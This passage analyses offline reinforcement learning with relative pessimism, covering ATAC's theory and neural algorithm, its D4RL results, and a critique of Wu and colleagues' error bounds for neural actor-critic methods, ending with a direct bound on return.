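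This holds for every β and requires neither completeness nor coverage of any other policy. With β = 0, the learner ignores the rewards. If F is rich enough, then for any departure from π_b the adversary can choose a function that makes it look harmful, so the learner imitates π_b. Absolute pessimism, which minimises the predicted return itself, has no such safe setting, because without the residual term the adversary can predict a return of zero for every policy.

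Like a threshold, the penalty allows the adversary to shift its estimate away from Q^π by a constant. Under absolute pessimism, the adversary's best shift is 1/(2λ(1 − γ)²). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, this is 5,000, although returns only range from 0 to 100. Limiting the shift to 1 takes λ = 5,000. A constant shift cancels in L, however.

The bandit with three arms makes the role of β concrete. If F contains all functions on the arms, the learner's best policy is

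π(a) = μ(a) · ( 1 + β (R̂(a) − R̄) ),

where R̄ is the average reward in the data, as long as no probability is negative. (If the learner's score included the penalty, the formula would have 2β in place of β.) Arms A, B and C have sample means of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2 and make up 30%, 69% and 1% of the data. Suppose now that the few records of C were lucky and its true mean is only 0.5, while the other two sample means are accurate.

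| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.935 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.954 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.887 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

As β increases, the learner gradually moves away from the behaviour policy, and it improves on that policy over a wide range of β. At very large β, the penalty allows almost no deviation from the sample means, and the learner mistakenly chooses the rare arm, as a greedy learner would.

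The finite-sample version of the result has the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy is worse than π_b by at most an optimisation error plus a term of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(D/n) + β V_max² D / ((1 − γ) n),

where D is log(|F||Π|/δ) for finite classes. The second term appears because the estimated residual of Q^π is not exactly zero, and β multiplies whatever it is. The bound still goes to zero if β grows more slowly than n. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, a million functions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and a million tuples, the first term is about 0.55 and the second about 0.03β, before constants. The choice of β then starts to matter at around 18.

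Matching the best policy that the data cover is harder and requires a suitable β, of order n^(2/3). The error then shrinks like n^(−1/3) if completeness holds and the policy class does not grow more complex during training. With PSPI's growing policy class, the rate would again be n^(−1/5), so relative pessimism does not speed up learning, but it does protect against a badly chosen β.

The adversary can also choose a model of the environment instead of a value function. Cheng and colleagues sketch a variant in which f is π's value function in a learned model, and the residual of f on the data measures the model's errors in rewards and transitions. ARMOR (Bhardwaj et al., 2023) combines relative pessimism with an adversarial dynamics model.

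### The neural algorithm, line by line

The practical version of Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC) uses one policy network and two value networks, f₁ and f₂. The policy network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over actions. Each value network has a delayed copy, known as a target network. Training starts with 100 epochs of behaviour cloning, in which the policy network learns to imitate the recorded actions while the value networks minimise only the residual loss (except when β = 0). Then come 900 epochs of the game, with 2,000 updates per epoch. Each update draws 256 tuples and does the following:

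1. Take a gradient step on each value network to reduce L(π, f) + β E_ω(f, π), where E_ω is the residual loss described below. The step size is 0.0005.
2. If the weights of any layer now have a norm above 100, scale them back to 100. The biases have no limit.
3. Take a gradient step on the policy network to increase L(π, f₁), with a step size a thousand times smaller. A multiplier keeps the policy's entropy above a minimum, so that it does not settle on single actions too early.
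4. Move each target network 0.5% of the way towards its value network.

The two step sizes approximate the two players' order of play. The value networks should stay close to the adversary's best reply to the current policy, because the policy changes little while they adapt. The slow policy steps replace PSPI's exponential update, and the algorithm has to store only one policy network. Cheng and colleagues chose the step sizes without online tests. They set β = 0, where the algorithm should imitate the data, and picked the combination with the lowest imitation error on two datasets.

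The limit on the weights keeps the value networks from growing ever steeper in order to rate π poorly, which is a real danger when β is small. Cheng and colleagues found the usual alternative, a penalty on large weights, less reliable. The policy step uses only f₁ because they found that using the smaller of the two networks' values made training unstable at low β, with the policy's loss switching back and forth between the networks.

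The residual loss is a mixture of two squared errors:

E_ω(f, π) = (1 − ω) · E[ (f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))² ] + ω · E[ (f(s, a) − r − γ f̄(s′, π))² ].

Here f̄ is the smaller of the two target networks' values. The first term is the naive loss, in which f appears in both the prediction and the target. The second term treats the target as fixed, as fitted Q-evaluation does. Cheng and colleagues use ω = 0.5.

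The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how the mixture helps with stability. At γ = 0.99, refitting to fixed targets (ω = 1) multiplies the estimate by 1.188 in every round, so it diverges. With ω = 0.5 the factor is 0.997, so the estimate converges, but halving the error takes about 200 rounds. An equal mixture is just below the limit of stability in this example, since the method diverges for any ω above 0.505.

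However, the mixture contains no helper function to subtract the noise, so the noise biases the estimates again. In the three-state example, where u is worth 10 and v is worth 0, the naive loss alone gave an estimated difference of 2.4. With ω = 0.5 and targets that have caught up, the estimate is 3.8. It reaches the correct 10 only at ω = 1, the setting at which training diverged in the other example. The noise does little harm in the simulated robots on which Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC, because their physics is essentially deterministic. The bias could be large in medical data, because transitions between a patient's states are not deterministic.

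### Results on D4RL

Cheng and colleagues used 24 datasets from D4RL. Twelve come from three simulated walking or hopping robots, with four datasets for each robot: one from random policies, one from half-trained ("medium") policies, one from the training history of such policies ("replay"), and one from a mix of medium and expert policies. The other twelve come from a simulated hand that uses a pen, a hammer, a door or a ball, with three datasets for each object: one from human demonstrations, one from policies cloned on those demonstrations, and one from experts. Scores are scaled so that 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

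The baselines were methods from 2020 and 2021. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the data, and COMBO combines this with a learned dynamics model. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to a standard algorithm, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating actions outside the data. Cheng and colleagues took the baselines' scores from the original papers. They also ran ATAC with absolute pessimism, which was the first test of PSPI with neural networks. The table gives median scores over ten random seeds at the end of training. The first row gives the average score across the twelve robot datasets.

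| Dataset | Behaviour | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL | COMBO | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot average | 34.7 | 68.4 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.1 | 54.6 | – |
| Halfcheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 10.2 | – |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 99.5 | 66.3 |
| Walker, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 56.0 | 25.2 | 73.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 | 111.1 | 112.2 | 91.5 |
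| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | – | – | 71.5 |

ATAC has the highest average on the robot tasks, and choosing the best of nine checkpoints raises it from 68.4 to 72.0. It does badly on the random halfcheetah data, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to insufficient convergence with the fixed step size. The absolute version does nearly as well as ATAC on many datasets but does worse than the behaviour policy on the medium-expert data for the hopper and the halfcheetah.

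Two problems make ATAC's lead over the baselines less convincing. First, Cheng and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset by testing the learned policies in the simulator, which an offline learner cannot do. Second, the comparisons with CQL and TD3+BC probably don't all use the same data. The main comparison runs ATAC on version 2 of the D4RL datasets and a second runs it on version 0, but both use the same published scores for CQL and TD3+BC, so at least one must mix versions. On the eight halfcheetah and walker datasets, ATAC averages 62.9 with version 2 and 51.8 with version 0, while CQL and TD3+BC each average 50.2. (The hopper data are left out because version 0 has a known bug.) On the walker's medium replay data, ATAC drops from 92.5 to 21.8, below both methods. Much of its lead over them could therefore come from the data rather than the algorithm.

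The comparison between relative and absolute pessimism is more informative, because both used the same code and data. On the hopper medium-expert data, ATAC, the relative version, beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, whereas the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. These results use the best checkpoint.

A harsher test pools all values of β, all seeds and all policies from the 100th epoch of the game onwards. The median policy beat the behaviour policy on 11 of the 16 datasets that remain after excluding the human and cloned data. The five exceptions all contain expert data, which leaves less room to improve. But even on the walker's medium replay data, where the median policy's return was 4.5 times that of the behaviour policy, at least 30% of the policies earned almost nothing. The neural algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to beat the behaviour policy at every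 point in training, and in practice someone would have to choose a checkpoint.

On the human and cloned data, ATAC and all the baselines did much worse than the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class Π does not contain the behaviour policy for these data. People's choices depend partly on what they did earlier, and a normal distribution that depends only on the current state cannot describe this. If this explanation is right, hospital data could have the same problem, since clinicians also act on more than the recorded state.

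The mixing weight ω in the residual loss affected both the stability of training and the quality of the policies. On three hopper datasets, training with ω = 1 was unstable, and on the medium replay data the one-step errors diverged. Training with ω = 0 was stable but gave poor policies. Intermediate values usually did much better than either, and ω = 0.5 did best on all three datasets.

### What the proofs no longer cover

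The improvement proof assumes that the adversary's reply is optimal. Suppose the value network's loss is above the true minimum by an amount Δ. The same chain of inequalities then gives

J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ ( L(π, f) − Δ ) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a gap Δ of 0.01 can reduce the return by 1. Because the training loss is not convex in the network's weights, we can't determine the size of Δ from the training curve.

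The target networks invalidate a different step of the proof, which requires Q^π to have zero penalty. The second part of E_ω compares f with a target that does not depend on f. If the target networks are too low by 1 everywhere, then at γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.5, Q^π has a penalty of about 0.49β. After division by 1 − γ, the guarantee allows a loss of 49β relative to the behaviour policy. This is about half a point out of 100 for β = 0.01, but nearly half of the range for β = 1. Random transitions have a similar effect, since without a helper they add β times the variance of the targets to the penalty of Q^π. Both problems vanish as β goes to zero, so small values of β remain the safer choice for the neural algorithm too.

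Restoring the helper would remove the penalty for noise, but it would add a third network to the game. The error bound of Kang and Jang for training with a helper rests mainly on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a loss F with minimum F* requires

½ ‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ c (F(x) − F*)

for some c > 0. The loss need not be convex. Kang and Jang assume this condition not only for the helper's problem but also for the value network's problem given the best helper. Their helper takes larger steps than the value network, by a factor of 1 + (L/ρ)², where L limits how fast the gradients change and ρ is the constant c for the helper. If L/ρ is 10, the factor is 101. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the two networks then converge to an exact solution of the minimax problem on the dataset.

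To bound the error on new data, Kang and Jang compare two training runs whose datasets differ in a single record and whose minibatches come in the same order. Up to optimisation error, the resulting value networks differ by order 1/n on average. According to their summary of earlier work, sufficiently wide networks satisfy the condition within some distance of their initial weights. This makes the condition plausible for very wide networks but does not establish it for the networks people train in practice.

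The result covers only the minimisation of a smoothed residual. The proof does not extend to ATAC, because ATAC's value networks also have to minimise L and its policy changes with every update. The result still suggests a design in which the helper learns fastest, the value network more slowly and the policy slowest. This would slow training further, since ATAC's policy steps are already a thousand times smaller than those of its value networks.

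The separate policy network creates another problem. The exponential update changes the policy in each state independently, but a policy network shares its weights across states, so improving its action in one state may worsen its action in another. The training data determine which states take priority in this tradeoff, but the regret bound requires the policy to do well in the states that the comparator visits.

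Suppose the network must take the same action in two states. Compared with the alternative, action x is better by 0.1 in the first state and worse by 2 in the second. The first state has 99% of the data, but the comparator spends half its time in each. Averaged over the data, x is better by 0.079, so gradient steps favour it. Averaged over the comparator's states, it is worse by 0.95, and the regret includes this error divided by 1 − γ. More data from the same source would not help, because the two states would keep the same weights.

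Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between the two averages, which is common in policy optimisation. Their theory assumes a policy update with low regret in the comparator's states. The only provably efficient update they know of is for linear value functions with softmax policies, and the optimiser they use for networks has no such guarantee. With a few discrete actions, computing the policy from the stored value networks avoids the trade-off, but needs as much memory as PSPI. This is difficult even to compute for continuous actions such as a drug dose, because the probabilities require an integral over all possible doses in each state.

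## How the error of neural value and policy networks splits into parts

The guarantees for ATAC assume that the value network is an optimal response to every policy, which nobody can check during training. Wu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner solves the game exactly. They study how much error remains from the finite dataset and from using ReLU networks to represent both the value function and the policy.

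### The game and its assumptions

Their learner combines relative pessimism with a hard constraint on the residual. L(π, f) is again the predicted advantage E_μ[f(s, π) − f(s, a)], and L_n(π, f) is its average over the n recorded tuples. The learned policy π̂ solves

max over π in Π_θ of min { L_n(π, f) : f a value network, Ê(f, π) ≤ ε },

where Π_θ is the set of policies that the policy network can represent. With y for the one-step target and E_n for the average over the dataset, the estimated residual is again

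Ê(f, π) = E_n[ (f(s, a) − y)² ] − min over g of E_n[ (g(s, a) − y)² ].

The paper's formula omits the square in the second term. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper repeats an estimator from Cheng and colleagues, who include the square. But a program that used the formula as printed would give wrong estimates. In the three-state example, where u is worth 10 and v is worth 0, the correct estimate for the true values is 0. Without the square, the best nonnegative helper is g = 0, its term equals −4.6 (minus the average target), and the estimate becomes 16.2 + 4.6 = 20.8.

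The benchmark is the policy π* that solves the same problem with unlimited data and with a class F of smooth functions in place of the networks:

max over π of min { L(π, f) : f in F, E(f, π) ≤ ε },

where E(f, π) is the true squared residual. Both problems use the same threshold ε.

Wu and colleagues rescale states and actions so that each pair is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube. A function is Hölder smooth of order ζ = k + r, with k a whole number and r between 0 and 1, if its derivatives up to order k are at most B in absolute value and its k-th derivatives differ by at most B·|x − y|^r between any two points x and y. With k = 0 and r = 1, these are the bounded functions whose slope never exceeds B. The smoothness assumption applies to value functions and to the probability densities of the policies' actions, so it excludes a policy that always gives one exact dose, because that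 policy has no density.

The completeness assumption is that T^π f belongs to F for every value network f and every policy in Π_θ. A ReLU network has kinks, so the Bellman operator must smooth them out. That is plausible if the transition probabilities vary smoothly with s and a, because T^π averages f over the possible next states. Deterministic transitions involve no such averaging, so some kinks can remain. The assumption may then fail for ζ above 1, including on the usual test problems, which are simulated robots with deterministic physics.

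The data need not be independent, but they must form a strictly stationary sequence, one whose statistics do not change over time. The correlation between the past and events j steps later must also fall at least as fast as c·exp(−b j^η) for positive constants b, c and η. One long record from a stable process can satisfy both conditions. Many short hospital stays joined end to end do not obviously satisfy them, particularly if clinical practice changed during data collection.

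The paper's definition of the constraint also has a small problem. It requires the value networks both to lie in F and to have a small residual. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it has continuous derivatives only if it is linear everywhere. Taken literally, the definition would limit the adversary to linear functions when ζ is above 1. The argument makes more sense if only the residual restricts the networks, so we assume this in the rest of the section.

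### The bound

Let P₀(π) be the score of a policy in the benchmark problem, that is, the lowest L(π, f) among smooth functions with a true squared residual of at most ε. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues is

E[ P₀(π*) − P₀(π̂) ] ≤ C₁ R_max d^(k + max(ζ,1)/2) n^(−ζ*/(d+2ζ*)) (log n)^(2+1/η) + C₂ √ε,

where ζ* = ζ·min(1, ζ) and the networks grow with n at a prescribed rate. The first term goes to zero as the dataset grows, though slowly when d is large. The second does not depend on n at all. C₁ and C₂ depend on how well the data cover certain policies, and much of what is questionable about the theorem is inside these two constants.

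### Changing one thing at a time

The benchmark problem differs from the learner's problem in three respects, and the proof changes them one at a time. This gives four scores for every policy:

| Score | Functions | Constraint applies to | Predicted advantage averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | smooth functions | true residual | μ |
| P₁ | networks | true residual | μ |
| P₂ | networks | true residual | the dataset |
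| P₃ | networks | estimated residual | the dataset |

The learner maximises P₃, but the theorem judges it by P₀. For any policy φ in Π_θ,

P₀(π*) − P₀(π̂) = [P₀(π*) − P₀(φ)] + [P₀(φ) − P₃(φ)] + [P₃(φ) − P₃(π̂)] + [P₃(π̂) − P₀(π̂)].

The third bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest P₃ in Π_θ. Going from P₀ to P₃ by way of P₁ and P₂, once for φ and once for π̂, then bounds the gap by 2A + 2B + C, with these parts:

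- A, the approximation error, is the largest difference between P₀ and P₁.
- B, the sampling error, is the largest difference between P₁ and P₂.
- C, which Wu and colleagues call the Bellman estimation error, is the difference between P₂ and P₃ for φ and for π̂, plus P₀(π*) − P₀(φ), the price of replacing π* by a policy that the network can represent.

(This C is unrelated to the concentrability coefficient, so from here on the text calls it the Bellman estimation error.)

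The assumption of an exact solution matters only for the third bracket. If the policy search falls short of the best score by one amount, and the value network gives π̂ a score that is too high by another, the third bracket is at most the sum of the two amounts, which can be added to the bound.

### Networks in place of smooth functions

Approximation theory bounds the error of approximating any smooth function with a network of a given size. If this error is at most δ at every point, then replacing f with its network approximation changes L by at most 2δ, because L is the difference between two averages of f. This gives A ≤ 2δ, the bound in the paper.

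This step has a gap. The proof bounds the distance from the adversary's worst smooth function to the nearest allowed network by the distance to the nearest network of any kind, which can be smaller. The worst smooth function will usually have a residual right at the threshold, so the nearest network may have a residual just over it and not be allowed.

We can repair this if F contains Q^π. Let g be the worst smooth function, and move it a fraction t of the way towards Q^π. Since Q^π has zero residual, this multiplies the residual of g by 1 − t everywhere. A network within δ of the new function has a root-mean-square residual of at most (1 − t)√ε + 2δ, so t = 2δ/√ε keeps it within the constraint. Moving towards Q^π raises the score by at most t times the distance in L between g and Q^π. As shown below, that distance is at most (1 + √C)√ε, where C is the concentrability coefficient of π. The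 approximation error is then at most 2(2 + √C)δ, compared with the paper's 2δ. With C = 4 the bound is four times as large, which is a modest increase, but the repair also requires √ε to be at least 2δ.

### Sample averages in place of expectations

To bound the sampling error, Wu and colleagues need the average of f(s, a) − f(s, π) over the dataset to be close to its expectation for every value network and every policy at once. They use an inequality for mixing data that Hang and Steinwart proved in 2017. In this inequality, n dependent records count roughly as n/(log n)^(2/η) independent ones, so a million records count as about 5,200 when η = 1 and about 72,000 when η = 2.

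The inequality also requires at least e^(3/b) records, which is about 20 if b = 1. If b = 0.1 and η = 1, so that the correlation falls by about a tenth per step, the requirement is about 10^13 records. A slowly changing process could therefore make the theorem inapplicable to any real dataset, even though such data may be usable in practice.

For a value network with p weights and ℓ layers, the resulting bound is of order

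R_max √( p ℓ log p ) · (log n)^(1/2 + 1/η) / √n.

The proof has V_max where this formula has R_max, so the constant includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases this term. The theorem follows from choosing a network size that makes the two about equal.

The formula contains the size of the value network but not the richness of the policy class, which looks like a mistake. Wu and colleagues fix φ and count how many essentially different functions f(s, φ) there are on the recorded states as f varies, but the bound has to hold for all φ together. Suppose the value class consists of the single function f(s, a) = a, where a is a dose between 0 and 1, so the count is one. Then f(s, φ) is the average dose that φ gives in s. A flexible policy class could contain a policy that gives high doses in exactly the recorded states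 and low doses everywhere else. For that policy, the average of f(s, φ) over the dataset would be near 1 and its expectation near 0.

In the corresponding lemma of Cheng and colleagues, the error term includes measures of both the policy class and the value class. Adding a policy-class term here would probably change the constants but not the rate, since the theorem gives the two networks the same order of width and depth.

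### How the residual becomes √ε

In the step from P₂ to P₃, the average stays the same but the set of allowed functions changes. Some networks have a true residual below ε and an estimated one above it, or the reverse. The adversary may therefore pick a function f₂ under the true constraint and a very different function f₃ under the estimated one. Comparing the two directly would not work, so the proof uses the fact that each has a small residual.

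This works through a form of the performance-difference identity. Because μ is the occupancy of the behaviour policy π_b, the time spent in each state equals the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, and hence

E_μ[f(s, π)] = (1 − γ) J_f(π) + γ E_μ[f(s′, π)].

Subtracting E_μ[f(s, a)] from both sides turns the left side into L(π, f). On the right, γ E_μ[f(s′, π)] − E_μ[f(s, a)] is minus the average residual minus the average reward, and the average reward is (1 − γ) J(π_b). Replacing J_f(π) by means of the telescoping identity then gives

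L(π, f) = (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)) + E_{d^π}[f − T^π f] − E_μ[f − T^π f].

So the predicted advantage is the true advantage plus two average residuals, one over the pairs that π visits and one over the data. The true advantage is the same for f₂ and f₃, so subtracting one prediction from the other cancels it and leaves four average residuals.

(A strictly stationary sequence is compatible with this identity, but only if we measure returns from a typical recorded state. For a hospital that means starting from a random day of a random stay and not from admission.)

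Under the true constraint, f₂ has a root-mean-square residual of at most √ε. For f₃ only the estimate is at most ε, so its true root-mean-square residual may be as large as √ε + e, where e is an estimation error that shrinks as n grows. This step extends a result of Cheng and colleagues to dependent data, and it is where completeness comes in. Putting the pieces together,

|L(π, f₂) − L(π, f₃)| ≤ (1 + C)(2√ε + e).

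The factor 1 + C is larger than necessary because Wu and colleagues multiply the average absolute residual by C when they move from d^π to μ. Changing the distribution while the residual is still squared, as in the inequalities that led from the residual to the return, gives a factor of 1 + √C. For C = 100, this is 11 instead of 101.

More surprisingly, the bound on the Bellman estimation error includes a √ε term that does not depend on the sample size. It shouldn't need one. If the networks could represent exactly the smooth class and the data were unlimited, the learner's problem would be identical to the benchmark problem, and the gap would be zero for every ε. The term appears because the proof bounds the residuals of f₂ and f₃ separately, as if they could err in opposite directions even when the two constraints nearly coincide.

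In a bandit, for example, the estimated constraint centres the version space on the sample means, while the true constraint centres it on the true means. If the arms' shares of the data equal μ, the two sets have the same shape, and their lowest predicted advantages differ only by the errors of the sample means, for any ε.

A sharper bound is available when the function class is convex, as the smooth class is. The lowest predicted advantage is then a convex function of the threshold. Suppose the estimated residual is never wrong by more than κ. The estimated constraint is then at least as strict as a true constraint at ε + κ and at most as strict as one at ε − κ, and convexity limits the difference between the scores at those two thresholds to

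2κ (1 + √C) / √(ε − κ).

With ε = 0.0001, κ = 0.000001 and C = 4, the sharper bound is about 0.0006, while the term 2(1 + C)√ε is 0.1. The sharper bound goes to zero as the amount of data grows. It doesn't apply directly to networks because they don't form a convex set, so it would have to be applied before the step from smooth functions to networks.

### What the bound implies about the return

Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the gap in the pessimistic objective, P₀, which can differ greatly from the gap in return.

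The earlier bandit has a common arm (99% of the data, mean 1.0) and a rare arm (1% of the data, mean 1.2). With unlimited data, the learner can estimate both means exactly, but in this example ε stays at 0.01. Always choosing the rare arm would improve on the behaviour policy by 0.198. However, the constraint lets the adversary lower the rare arm's value to about 0.2 while hardly changing the common arm's, which gives the rare arm a score of −0.80. Copying the behaviour policy scores 0, and every policy in between has a negative score. The learner therefore copies the behaviour policy, as does the benchmark policy π*, so the gap in the objective is exactly zero even though the loss in return is 0.198. The learner would switch to the rare arm only if ε were below about 0.0004.

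Relative pessimism does allow some conclusions about the return. If F contains Q^π, then, as for ATAC, π_b scores zero and each score is a lower bound on the true improvement:

P₀(π) ≤ (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)).

Let Δ be the gap P₀(π*) − P₀(π̂). If π* had the option of copying π_b, then P₀(π*) is at least zero, P₀(π̂) is at least −Δ, and therefore

J(π_b) − J(π̂) ≤ Δ / (1 − γ).

So a small gap in the objective does protect against doing much worse than current practice. To compete with some better policy π, we also need its score not to be too far below its true advantage. Every function in its version space has a root-mean-square residual of at most √ε, so the identity gives

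P₀(π) ≥ (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)) − (1 + √C)√ε,

where C is the concentrability coefficient of π. If π was among the policies available to π*, it follows that

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ Δ + (1 + √C)√ε ] / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001 and C = 4, the √ε term is 3, with returns ranging from 0 to 100. In the bandit, where γ = 0 and C = 100, the term is 1.1, and the actual loss was 0.198. A bound on the return should therefore include a √ε term to account for the loss caused by pessimism at a fixed threshold, even if a bound on the objective doesn't need one.

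Δ is on the scale of L, which measures advantages multiplied by 1 − γ, so no policy's true advantage can exceed R_max on this scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more on Δ therefore gives no information, and at γ = 0.99 a bound of 0.1 still allows a loss of 10 in return.

### A coverage condition inside the constants

The remaining part of the Bellman estimation error is P₀(π*) − P₀(φ), where φ is a network policy close to π*. To bound it, Wu and colleagues compare functions from the version spaces of the two policies, passing through Q^φ and Q^{π*}. They therefore need to know how far a function with a small residual can be from the true value function on the data. Their lemma is

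E_μ[ |f − Q^φ| ] ≤ √( E(f, φ) ) / (1 − γC).

The proof splits f − Q^φ into the residual f − T^φ f and the difference T^φ f − T^φ Q^φ. At each pair (s, a), this difference is γ times the expected value of f − Q^φ at the next pair. Let μ′ be the distribution of that next pair, when (s, a) comes from μ and φ picks the next action. If μ′ is at most C times μ everywhere, then x = E_μ[|f − Q^φ|] satisfies

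x ≤ √( E(f, φ) ) + γC x.

Collecting the terms in x gives (1 − γC) x ≤ √( E(f, φ) ), and dividing by 1 − γC gives the lemma, but this division is valid only if γC < 1. With γ = 0.99 and C = 2, the lemma would bound an average of absolute values by a negative number.

C must therefore be below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99, and it can never be below 1. For stationary data, μ′ and μ have the same state distribution, so the ratio μ′/μ reduces to φ(a | s)/π_b(a | s). The policy then cannot choose any action more than about 1.01 times as often as the clinicians did in any state. With a handful of possible doses, a policy that always picks the same dose in a given state would meet this limit only if the clinicians picked that dose more than 99% of the time in that state.

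The condition is just as restrictive if C is the usual ratio of occupancies. When rewards are nonnegative, d^φ ≤ Cμ implies

J(φ) ≤ C · J(π_b).

If the behaviour policy's return is 70, a policy with C below 1.01 has a return below about 70.7. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 11% above the behaviour policy's return. A guarantee under this condition would rarely cover a policy worth learning.

None of this is visible in the statement of the theorem. The proof arrives at a term

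2(1 + C)√ε / (1 − γC),

where C belongs to policies near π*, and then absorbs everything except √ε into C₂. Even in the best case, C = 1, the factor in front of √ε is 400 at γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.0001 the term equals 4, which is four times the largest possible true advantage on the objective's scale when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound on the distance between Q^φ and Q^{π*} needs another condition of this kind, since it holds only if the densities of φ and π* differ by less than 1 − γ.

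The lemma also uses a different notion of coverage from Wu and colleagues, who define it through a policy's occupancy. The lemma needs μ′ ≤ Cμ, which a bound on the occupancy ratio does not imply. Suppose that in state s the clinicians choose action a 99.8% of the time and action b otherwise. Action a leads back to s, while action b leads to state x for one step and then back to s. A policy φ that always chooses a in s has all its occupancy on the pair (s, a). That pair has 99.6% of the data when γ = 0.99, so the occupancy ratio is 1.004 and satisfies the cap. But suppose that in x the policy φ would choose an action that the clinicians never tried there. The data contain the pair (s, b), and one step from there under φ leads to x and the untried action, where μ is zero. The ratio μ′/μ is therefore infinite, even though φ itself would never reach x.

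Both difficulties come from applying the coverage ratio at every step. The error at one pair depends on the error at the next, which costs a factor γC, and the error after that costs another. The sum of the powers of γC converges only when γC is below 1. One can avoid this by following the residuals along the whole path before changing the distribution. The difference f − Q^φ at (s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the residuals that φ meets from there on. If C′ is the largest ratio between μ and the occupancy of φ on trajectories that start from recorded pairs, this gives

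E_μ[ |f − Q^φ| ] ≤ C′ √( E(f, φ) ) / (1 − γ).

Here the ratio appears once, and any finite C′ is sufficient. The repair still requires coverage on paths that start wherever the data start, including state x in the example. This is a stronger condition than coverage of the path of φ from its usual starting point.

The paper's formula for π* maximises over Π_θ, the same set the learner uses. On that reading, one can take φ = π*, which makes P₀(π*) − P₀(φ) zero and the lemma and the cap unnecessary. The theorem would then compare the learned policy only with policies that the network can represent, which is also how Xie and colleagues state their guarantee for the exact procedure.

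### Coverage of the learned policy

Coverage of π̂ remains a problem even when φ = π*. The error split contains P₃(π̂) − P₀(π̂), and bounding this term with average residuals introduces the concentrability coefficient of π̂. Wu and colleagues state that C₁ and C₂ depend on this coefficient, and that C₁ may be very large when coverage is poor. They call the requirement partial coverage because it concerns only π̂ and policies near π*.

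This is weaker than it sounds because the learned policy depends on the dataset, which makes its coefficient a random quantity, unknown before training. The coefficient can't really be a constant in a bound on an average over datasets. Making the statement precise would require bounding the coefficient for every policy the learner might return. That is close to the assumption in earlier theory that the data cover all policies, an assumption pessimism was supposed to make unnecessary.

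The dependence comes from the choice of objective. P₀(π̂) is the lowest advantage over a version space, and if the data cover π̂ poorly, this minimum can drop sharply when the estimated constraint is slightly stricter than the true one. The size of the drop does not matter for the return, as long as the learner's score for π̂ was not above its true advantage. For this, only one function, Q^π̂, has to satisfy the estimated constraint.

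### A direct argument for the return

The telescoping argument of Xie and colleagues, with networks as the function class, therefore bounds the return without using P₀. Let δ be the largest distance between Q^π and the nearest value network, over all π in Π_θ. Let e_n be the largest difference between L_n and L, and let e again be the error in the root-mean-square residual. The argument has three steps.

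1. Some network is within δ of Q^π̂. Its residual is at most 2δ everywhere, so it passes the test if ε is at least 4δ² plus an allowance for noise. The score P₃(π̂) is then at most (1 − γ)(J(π̂) − J(π_b)) + 2δ + e_n.
2. For any comparator π in Π_θ, P₃(π) ≤ P₃(π̂), because π̂ has the highest score.
3. The function that attains P₃(π) has a root-mean-square residual of at most √ε + e. By the identity for L, P₃(π) is at least (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)) − (1 + √C)(√ε + e) − e_n.

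Together these give

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ (1 + √C)(√ε + e) + 2δ + 2e_n ] / (1 − γ),

where C is the concentrability coefficient of the comparator only. There is no cap on C, and the coverage of π̂ does not appear. The approximation error δ, the sampling error e_n and the residual error e are still there, so this is the same three-way split, but it now applies to the quantity that one cares about.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001 and C = 4, the term in √ε is again 3. If the proof of Wu and colleagues' theorem needs the cap, the theorem gives no bound for this comparator, because C exceeds the cap of 1.01. A comparator with C = 1 satisfies the cap, but the term with the factor 400 then allows a loss of 400 in the return, compared with 2 under the direct argument.

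The difference between the two routes is easiest to see in an identity that Cheng and colleagues prove for ATAC. For any comparator π, any learned policy π̂ and any function f, it writes (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π̂)) as

E_μ[f − T^π̂ f] − E_{d^π}[f − T^π̂ f] + E_{d^π}[f(s, π) − f(s, π̂)] + L(π̂, f) − L(π̂, Q^π̂).

The identity is exact and contains no coverage coefficient. A coefficient enters only once, when the average over d^π has to be estimated from data that follow μ. If the comparator is the behaviour policy, then d^π equals μ, the first two terms cancel, and protection against doing worse than that policy requires no further coverage.

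Cheng and colleagues remark that a constrained version of ATAC would improve its rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/2) but would be harder to implement. These rates hold for independent tuples and a function class whose complexity does not grow with n. For networks that grow with the dataset, δ and the sampling error must be balanced as in the neural theorem, and the rate is slower.

Wu and colleagues show how to control the sample averages when the records depend on each other, and how to account for the distance between networks and smooth functions. Both results should carry over to the direct argument, once the sampling bound also accounts for the policies, but the way they combine the two results needs to be replaced.

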